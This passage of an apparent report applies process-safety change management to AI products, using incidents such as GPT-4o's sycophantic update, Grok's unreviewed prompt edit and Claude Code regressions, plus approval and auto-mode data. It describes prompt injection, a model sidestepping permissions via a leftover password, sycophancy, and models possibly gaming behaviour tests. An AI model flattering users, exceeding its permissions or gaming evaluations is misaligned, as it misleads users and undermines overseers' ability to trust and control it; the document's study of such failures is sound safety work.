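Three thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The developer would need about three million to support a rate below 1 in 1,000,000.

Driverless cars are a useful test of the argument. They also rely on machine learning, and nobody can fully derive their behaviour from a specification, yet they have an operating domain that a regulator can enlarge or reduce. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the premise that uses are open-ended. That premise describes a model before anyone has built a product with it. A company that builds a product can restrict its uses, although this makes the product less general.

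### A basis for one deployment

A company can set a design basis for a deployment, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, time limits and human approvals in a particular use. Khlaaf similarly recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended application. Dobbe is pessimistic about general-purpose AI, but Dobbe's argument also supports this approach. Dobbe considers safety a property of the whole system, including its users and procedures, so a model can't be safe in isolation. Weather models used in aviation sometimes produce wrong forecasts, but flying remains safe because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

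Many limits on a deployment work without any prediction of how the model will behave. If an assistant's account has no permission to change the customer database, an engineer can confirm this by trying to change it from that account. A relief valve is similarly useful because it opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

These limits restrict the kinds of damage an assistant can do, but an assistant that is allowed to send email can still send a disastrous message. A more capable model may also get around a limit that held for its predecessor, for example by using a password that somebody left in a file. In that case nobody has changed the permissions, but an assumption behind them no longer holds. The company should therefore review a new model as a change even if everything around it stays the same.

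That is difficult when another company supplies the model. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model without notice, so a product's owner can't assume that the safety case still describes the system in use. The Richmond refinery had a similar problem when the sulphur in its crude rose while the pipes and control settings stayed the same. A product owner can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, or at least to announce each change early enough for the owner to test it.

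Dobbe would avoid the difficulty in many safety-critical settings by using simpler models or no AI. This is good advice where a simpler system can do the job, but it helps less when a company's customers want an assistant because it can do many different things.

### A coding assistant in three releases

Suppose a software company gives its programmers an AI coding assistant. In the first release, the assistant suggests edits. A programmer accepts or rejects each one, and a colleague reviews the code before it goes into use. In the second release, the assistant runs commands on the programmer's computer after the programmer approves each one. In the third, it works alone for up to eight hours. The company particularly wants to avoid the accidental destruction of its live customer database, and tolerates it at most once in 100 years for each team.

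All the figures here are invented. The assistant produces one action in a million that would destroy the database, and each person who checks an action misses the danger one time in ten. A record for one team could look like this:

| Entry | Release 1: suggests edits | Release 2: runs commands with approval | Release 3: works unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | The company's own code | The company's own code | The company's own code |
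| Access to the live database | None directly | Through the programmer's account | Through the programmer's account |
| Longest work without a person | One suggestion | One command | Eight hours |
| Actions a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| People who check an action before it takes effect | Two | One | None |
| Model version | A | A | A |
| Expected accidents | One in 5,000 years | One in 500 years | One in 5 years |
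| Limit | One in 100 years | One in 100 years | One in 100 years |

The colleague's review no longer counts in release 2 because a command takes effect at once. The expected frequency is therefore 20,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, ten times the original but still well within the limit. In release 3 the assistant takes ten times as many actions and nobody checks them, so the frequency rises to 0.2 a year, 1,000 times the original.

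The company gave the assistant access to the database on the assumption that a programmer would approve every command. A reviewer who compared release 3 only with release 2 would see the same model, work and access, and might think removing the approvals only affected convenience. The record has to state the assumption next to the permission, because otherwise release 3 will keep the access without the safeguard that justified it.

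The team could exceed the limit before release 3 arrives. Programmers tired of approving commands may choose a setting that lets certain kinds run without approval. If half of all commands run this way and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the chance that a dangerous command gets through rises from 0.1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The expected frequency becomes 0.011 a year, or one accident in about 91 years. The risk would be lower if the team exempted only harmless commands, such as those that read a file. Because the setting can change without a new release, the record should also include the share of commands that run without approval, taken from the assistant's logs.

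Improving the model would not solve the problem in release 3, because even if a new version made dangerous errors half as often, the team could still expect an accident every ten years. A better remedy is to let the assistant work on a copy of the database, from an account that can't reach the live one. If this barrier fails for one dangerous action in 100, the expected accident frequency returns to 0.002 a year. A forgotten password could defeat the barrier, so the company would have to search for passwords the assistant can reach and retest the barrier with each new model.

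The evidence also has to match the release. The company would need about three million actions without a dangerous one to support its figure of one in a million. Twenty thousand suggestions from each of 150 teams would provide that many in a year, but mainly as evidence about release 1. During eight hours of unattended work, an early mistake can affect hundreds of later actions, and nobody corrects it in between. The record should therefore name the release, model version and run length for each piece of evidence.

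With these entries, the reviewer could write a decision on release 3:

> We refuse release 3 as proposed. Release 2 gave the assistant access to the live database because a programmer would approve every command. Release 3 removes that approval. Expected accidents are 1,000 times the release 1 figure, and our limit is 50 times. We will reconsider if the assistant works on a copy and has no route to the live database. If we then approve it, we will require the full analysis to be repeated before anyone restores live access, extends the eight-hour limit or changes the model.

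At a rate of one accident per team every 500 years, a supplier with 1,000 such customers should expect two accidents a year, even if every customer is within its own limit. The supplier knows when the model changes, and the customer knows what the assistant's account can access, so neither can keep the whole record alone.

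## AI product changes that added up or escaped review

A developer can change an AI product in many ways besides replacing the model, and people outside the company can't see some of these changes.

| What can change | What it does | Who can normally see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, which determine the output | The developer; users too if the model gets a new name |
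| Training signals | Scores that make some kinds of answer more likely | The developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Tools | Functions such as searching the web or running code | The developer and usually the user |
| Permissions | What the model may do without asking | The user or an administrator |
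| Default settings | For example, how long the model works on an answer | Anyone who checks the settings |
| Serving software | Programs that run the model and store conversations | The developer |
| Human approval step | Who checks an action, and how carefully | The customer; the developer sees only part of it |

An outside evaluator can test an AI product's output but often can't tell which product change altered it. A company may even release new weights under an existing model name. OpenAI made five major updates in a year to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

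A change that is harmless on its own can also clash with something already running. OpenAI traced a July 2026 outage to a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. A product can also get worse because people use it differently. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's inquiry into complaints about its coding assistant, found that more and more sessions used compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising it. Performance fell with each compaction in a session. Heavier use had caused similar trouble with the steam dump at Centrica's power station.

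### GPT-4o: improvements that combined badly

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

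OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it described a combination of changes. Developers usually test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

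An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 1.2 points above. With any one new signal added, the flattering answer still scores 1.8 points lower overall, so training favours honesty and a test of that change alone would find nothing wrong. With all three added, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, and training begins to favour flattery.

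OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company's behavioural specification discouraged it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Like two safeguards connected to the same sensor, the user trial and the new training signal both measured whether people liked the answers, so the trial was a weak check for sycophancy.

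The episode partly fits the idea of accumulated approved changes, because several changes passed separately and together weakened one safeguard. But they arrived in a single release, and OpenAI assessed their combined effect with tests that did not cover what had changed, which makes the case closer to Nimrod and its poor safety case. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part".

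Outsiders had even less information. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback, looking for changes that could explain the flattery. But staff had edited the prompt on Sunday as a remedy, so a difference between the two versions could have been part of the fix rather than the cause. The comparison would also have missed the training signals.

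OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected people to notice little difference. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A chemical plant that adopted this rule would have no shortened review for minor changes.

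### Grok: an edit that went round the review

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompts.

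This was an unreviewed change, though hardly a creeping one, because a single edit had an obvious effect within hours. It also differs from the valve washing at Clairton, which workers saw as a way of doing a job, because xAI already had a review procedure for this kind of change. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Two such incidents in about three months suggest that staff could easily skip the review.

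xAI promised additional checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now compare versions, provided the published text is the one in use. The public evidence for what happened is mainly xAI's own statement, which, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

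### Claude Code: three faults that looked like one

In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates in force | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company accepted the trade |
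| A feature to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it passed code reviews and automated tests |
| A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of testing found no decline |

Only the first two overlapped, for 12 days, but that was enough to make the reports confusing. Suppose 80% of users kept the new default and, independently, 20% returned to an idle session. Then 64% had only the first problem, 4% only the second, 16% both and 16% neither. Users would have described different symptoms, and any single cause engineers proposed would have failed to explain some cases. Anthropic began investigating in early March and could not at first tell the reports from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from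 Anthropic's own staff, who took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change shows how easily a test can miss a small decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If a model normally solves about 70% of tasks and a change lowers that by three percentage points, testers need roughly 1,900 tasks for each version before the drop is twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). With 200 tasks, they would probably dismiss the drop as noise.

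None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so an evaluator who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. Users with good records could detect the problems. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt, have more staff use the public version and release riskier changes gradually.

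All these companies were able to reverse their changes. OpenAI restored the old model in about five days, and by 15 May xAI had reversed its edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The slowest reversal at Anthropic took 34 days. These were mostly faults of quality or conduct, and none was a disaster like those at Bhopal or Texas City. They are evidence that changes can combine or escape review in AI products, but they give little indication of how much damage this could do. The harm from sycophancy is particularly hard to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the GPT-4o update as endorsing harmful ideas, and restoring the old model did not undo any decisions users had made on the updated model's advice.

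### Does human approval weaken with use?

A rollback can't recover a deleted database, so many products ask a person to approve risky actions first. That safeguard can weaken even if the software doesn't change.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can let it run every action without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

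Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and among the company's own staff, interventions per session fell while success on the hardest tasks doubled. But most interruptions had little to do with danger. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder also calls the rise in interruptions slight. An interruption may come too late to stop an irreversible action, though such actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of almost a million actions through the API, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, which is still about 8,000.

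The doubling may also exaggerate how much individuals change. If people who like automatic approval were about 2.7 times as likely as others to reach 750 sessions, their share would rise from 20% to 40% even if nobody changed their habits.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code on public software projects over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

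The study did not measure code quality, and reviewers would have been right to approve more if the code had improved. A follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), slightly weakens the case that reviewers became careless. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in four standard measures of how informative the comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as specific as before.

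The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with a known right answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because a careful reviewer would approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. The testers also knew the code was not their own, and may have cared less than they would about a real project.

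Even so, the figure is far from the one assumed in the coding assistant example, where a programmer missed 10% of dangerous commands. If the programmer missed 86% of them, the second release would destroy the database about once in 58 years instead of once in 500, which would exceed the company's limit of once in 100 years.

People seem to review some approval requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, perhaps because plans are less frequent and each matters more to them. This suggests that asking for approval less often, and about larger decisions, could make it a better safeguard.

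### Are AI companies normalising deviance?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies are becoming complacent. In passages quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to them. He says companies increasingly let a model's output trigger consequential actions, although the model does not follow instructions reliably. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

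One reply to Rehberger is that companies may accept the risk knowingly. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, allows that organisations may have to live with prompt injection, but warns them against dismissing it as routine. NASA also accepted its eroded seals in formal reviews, so a recorded decision to accept a risk does not by itself answer Rehberger's argument.

Measuring how well a safeguard works is better than relying only on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far. Anthropic has been replacing individual approvals with auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a preview for teams in March, reached all users in July, and became the default on most plans in August. Before making it the default, the company tested it on the same commands it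 had shown to the 1,053 testers, and auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. An outside firm also tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded.

The vendor commissioned the outside test and reported the results, which leave room for doubt. Under the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests, 720 independent failed attacks would support a success rate below about 1 in 240. But ten attempts at one scenario are not really independent. If each scenario counts only once, the bound is about 1 in 24. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older model, and a real attacker could adapt them to the current one.

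The baseline is a more serious weakness. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and by then the average user was approving almost everything. Auto mode passed easily, even though it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If Anthropic had decided in advance that a check could miss at most 5% of dangerous commands, both the human testers and auto mode would have failed.

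## Which cumulative-change checks carry over to AI releases

A company could apply seven plant checks to its AI releases: a fixed baseline, a change register, the replacement-in-kind test, expiry dates for temporary changes, periodic revalidation, a creeping-change workshop and independent audit. Anthropic's test of auto mode lacked a fixed baseline. Each check works in plants because of some condition there, and not all of those conditions hold for AI.

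### Is AI too different?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that its developers must reinvent safety. They point to disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal, where people knew about the dangers beforehand but organisations failed to act. Constant rushing, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news contributed to such disasters, and Kroll and colleagues find the same conditions across the technology industry. But they warn against copying only the outward forms of safety practice, because audits and documents can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

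Lee and colleagues explain that the comparison can mislead because traditional safety cases depend on predictability, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs and engineers understand how the components behave. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and wider access to tools. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, concluded in early 2025 that AI lacked the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. Dobbe takes this as a reason to adopt system safety methods, though it could equally be a reason to doubt that they will work.

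These arguments mostly address different subjects. Kroll and colleagues write about organisations, where a manager with a deadline can be as careless in approving a model as in approving a pipe. Lee and colleagues write about evidence. Plant checks that depend on records and decisions should therefore carry over well, while those that depend on predicting how a part will behave should carry over badly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take a similar middle position. They find the established methods usable but would reinterpret the terms, so that a repair may mean retraining a model and exposure may mean the number of tool calls.

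Accumulated change is harder to control in AI products than in process plants. A plant might make 60 changes in five years, while a software company can edit a prompt several times in a week. Even a complete list of components does not show how an AI product will behave. Unlike corrosion, attackers look for the weakest safeguard and adapt when a company strengthens it. Ordinary users find new uses for the product, and a supplier may replace the model while the product's owner changes nothing.

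Other differences make cumulative change easier to check and reverse in AI releases than in a process plant. Nobody could rebuild the Grangemouth cracker as it was in 1985 to compare it with the plant of 2000, but a developer that keeps its old models, prompts and software can run the same tests on both versions in an afternoon. Logs, where a company keeps them, can record every action the product took. A developer can also roll back many releases quickly.

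### Registers, replacements and expiry dates

A change register for an AI product would list every change, from model weights to approval steps, with the date, the reason and the safeguards affected. An engineer can work out a plant's present state from its register because the plant is in only one state at a time. Companies often try changes to AI products on some users first, so several versions can run at once. With ten such experiments, each independently on or off for each user, there can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. An engineer then can't tell from dates alone which version produced a bad answer. Pan and colleagues recommend logs that link each task to the exact configuration, the tools used, the permissions checked and any human intervention.

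With such logs, an AI register could be better than a plant's, because software can write an entry whenever someone changes a setting. An edit that bypasses review, like the one to Grok's prompt, would still leave a record. But a supplier's unannounced change would not appear in the register. The product's owner can catch some of these changes by running a small, fixed set of tests every day and treating any unexplained shift in the results as a change.

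The replacement-in-kind test carries over badly. It works in plants when a part's specification covers everything about the part that matters for safety, and no specification of a model's behaviour comes close to doing that. Safety also depends on where a component is used. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. A company that puts a familiar model into a new product could make the same mistake.

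The exemption could still apply to changes that a company can confirm by direct comparison. For example, it might move the same model, prompt and tools to a new server and check that the outputs match on a fixed set of inputs. A new version of the model would never qualify, even if the supplier called it a minor update. Pan and colleagues would have companies document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer be valid. This would be burdensome in a plant, but a software company can automate much of it.

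Expiry dates should work better in AI products than in plants, where somebody has to notice the date and restore the safeguard. An administrator can give an assistant access to a database that ends automatically at six o'clock on Friday. An emergency prompt edit, such as OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery, could expire the same way. Staff can still renew an exception repeatedly, so its age should be counted from the first approval, as with a bypass.

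The restored safeguard may also no longer suit the product. Suppose a company switches off a filter for three weeks and installs a new model in the second week. When the filter comes back on, nobody will have tested it with the new model. The company should test the two together, much as a technician simulates a high temperature after repairing a high-temperature trip.

### Ten releases and a one-point tolerance

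A company can set a fixed baseline by keeping an old version of the product and testing each new release against it. In an invented example, an assistant takes a forbidden action in 5% of test tasks, and the company blocks any release that fails more than one percentage point more often than the previous one. The true failure rate rises by half a point with each of the next ten releases, reaching 10%.

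| Release | True failure rate | Rise since previous release | Rise since reference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 6.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

If the tests measured these rates exactly, all ten releases would pass and the failure rate would double. If each release were instead compared with the reference version, using the same tolerance, release 3 would fail.

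Real tests are noisy. If two versions have failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the company tests each on *n* different tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

With 4,000 tasks for each version, this is about 0.5 points for release 1, as large as the rise. On average, about two of the ten releases will look better than their predecessors, although all ten are worse. About two others will exceed the tolerance. If the team retests a blocked release with new tasks, it will pass about four times in five.

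When each release is compared with the reference version, the rise grows from release to release while the noise hardly changes. Release 3 fails the check about five times in six, and release 4 about 97% of the time. By release 10 the difference is 5 points with a standard error of about 0.6, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the company would need about 16,000 tasks per version for release 1, but only about 220 for release 10.

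The company can reduce the noise further by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose that on 1% of the tasks, release 1 succeeds where the reference version failed, and on another 1.5% it fails where the reference version succeeded. Only these changed results add noise, so the standard error over 4,000 tasks falls to about √(0.025 / 4,000), or 0.25 points, which is half the earlier figure. A plant can't make this comparison once it has rebuilt its old equipment.

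These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is often too optimistic. Pan and colleagues analysed records of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple model predicted. Its rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2.1% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Correcting for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the trend could have been chance. The same correction would raise the noise between the first two versions of the assistant from 0.5 to about 0.7 points.

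An old test can also become a poor measure of safety because it contains no attacks invented since it was written. Training may make this worse, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of their behaviour. The developer can keep some tasks secret and add new ones each year. If it still has the reference version, it can run the new tasks on that version too, which gives a baseline for later releases.

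A fixed threshold also needs someone who can tell when a model has crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

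### Regular reviews and workshops

Revalidation every five years suits plants because most of the equipment stays the same in between. The equivalent for an AI product is a full assessment of its present state on a date set in advance, whether or not a release is due. A product that changes five times a week will change 130 times in six months, which makes 8,385 possible pairs of changes, nearly five times as many as for a plant with 60 changes in five years. Reviewers could not discuss every pair, but they could test the complete product under attack or with a safeguard switched off. Such tests would often be too dangerous in a running plant. The calendar should not be the only trigger, and a company could also require an early review when test results have moved a set amount from the reference.

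Some reviews of AI companies already follow a schedule of this kind. Anthropic produced Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during one month. METR intends to repeat it periodically instead of tying it to releases, which makes it the closest of these reviews to revalidation. Such reviews can take months. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, by which time the product in the example would have changed about 80 times.

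A creeping-change workshop for an AI product would bring together engineers, security specialists, customer support staff and daily users. They could work through discussion prompts such as "permissions", "approval settings", "new uses" and "workarounds". In plants, the method depends on candid front-line staff. With an AI product, many of the front-line staff work for the customer, and a gradual shift in the model's behaviour may have gone unnoticed.

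Logs can make up for some of this. Before the workshop, an analyst could compare this month's sessions with those of a year ago and list the differences, such as longer unattended runs or more actions without approval. The participants could then explain them. For example, one team might have switched off approvals because the requests kept interrupting an overnight job. The workshop should also cover approved changes, because skipping them, as E.ON does, would exclude much of what a careful AI company changes.

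### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor at a refinery can compare the company's records with the process safety rule and then check whether the relief valve is there. Cotra doubts that AI is ready for this kind of audit, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This objection applies less to an audit of change management, because an outsider can establish whether a company recorded a change, reran its tests and kept to its own limit without deciding how dangerous the model is.

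Two AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto its publications. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

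The terms vary, and those in the table come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
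| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR previously had weaker rights at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it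 wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence was missing. However, readers who see only the conclusions can't compare measurements from one report to the next, so they have to rely on METR to notice a gradual change.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none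 can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

That restriction would weaken a creeping-change workshop too. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

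The ability to compare versions also matters for evaluating accumulated change. According to Mowshowitz, METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. METR will have access to checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages, so it can look for changes during the run. Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, which is like checking a plant's gauges before relying on their readings. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

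Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Transluce saves the tests from its first visit and repeats them on the models it finds in 2027, it can measure how much the models have changed. Under the pilot's terms, the public would see that comparison only for models that OpenAI has released.
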